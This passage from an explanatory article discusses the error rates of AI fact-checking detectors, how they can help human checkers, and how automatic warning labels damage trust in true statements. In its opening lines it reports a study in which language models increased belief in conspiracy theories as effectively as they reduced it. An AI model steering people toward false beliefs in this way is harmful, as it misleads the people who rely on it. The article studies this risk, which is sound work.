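He, Horne and Nevo cite two other experiments. In a 2024 study, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In a preliminary 2026 study, language models increased such beliefs as effectively as they reduced them. Chatbots can evidently persuade people in either direction, so whether they help readers depends on whether what they say is accurate.

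### Uses that can tolerate the errors

A detector's mistakes do the least harm when it only ranks claims for human checkers. A journalist would find about one false statement in every nine of the 320 that the 70% detector flagged, compared with one in 20 if she picked statements at random. A false alarm takes a few minutes of her time and does not affect the speaker. The 15 false statements that the detector missed get no less scrutiny than they would have without it. A model that gives each claim a score is more useful still, because checkers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time.

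*Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review of research on health communication, describes a similar role, in which models supply provisional judgements, reasons and pointers to evidence. This works only if the checkers do not simply accept the label, and many participants in the experiment with GPT-5.1 simply accepted it.

Researchers can also use a flawed detector to estimate how common false statements are, if they know its error rates. Solving for the base rate gives

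b = (share flagged − (1 − s)) ÷ (r + s − 1)

With 32% of statements flagged and *r* and *s* both at 70%, the estimate is 0.02 ÷ 0.4, or 5%, which is correct. But if the specificity were 68%, the same 32% would imply that there were no false statements. The error rates must be measured on the same kind of statements as those in the estimate, and a benchmark of fact-checked claims does not provide such rates.

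Answering people who ask about a claim is riskier, but less risky than checking everything. People presumably ask about claims that sound suspicious, so more of those claims are false and a verdict of "false" is more often right. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that LIAR-New, in which most claims are false, may resemble what such a service would receive. A chatbot can also show its sources and explain what it doesn't know.

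Automatic labels have none of these safeguards. In the example with 1,000 statements, 285 true ones would carry a warning. If readers reacted to warnings as participants in the first GPT-5.1 study reacted to a verdict of "false", the total loss of trust would be about ten times as large for true statements as for false ones (285 × 0.96 against 35 × 0.78). Automatic removal is worse, because readers can no longer see the statement and notice the mistake.

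If 5% of the statements on a platform were false and a detector caught 70% of them, it would need a specificity of about 99.6% for nine out of ten of its warnings to be right. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 730 true statements, similar to those people post on the platform, with no false alarms. The PolitiFact test of GPT-5.4 had 201 true claims, and the model flagged about 69 of them.
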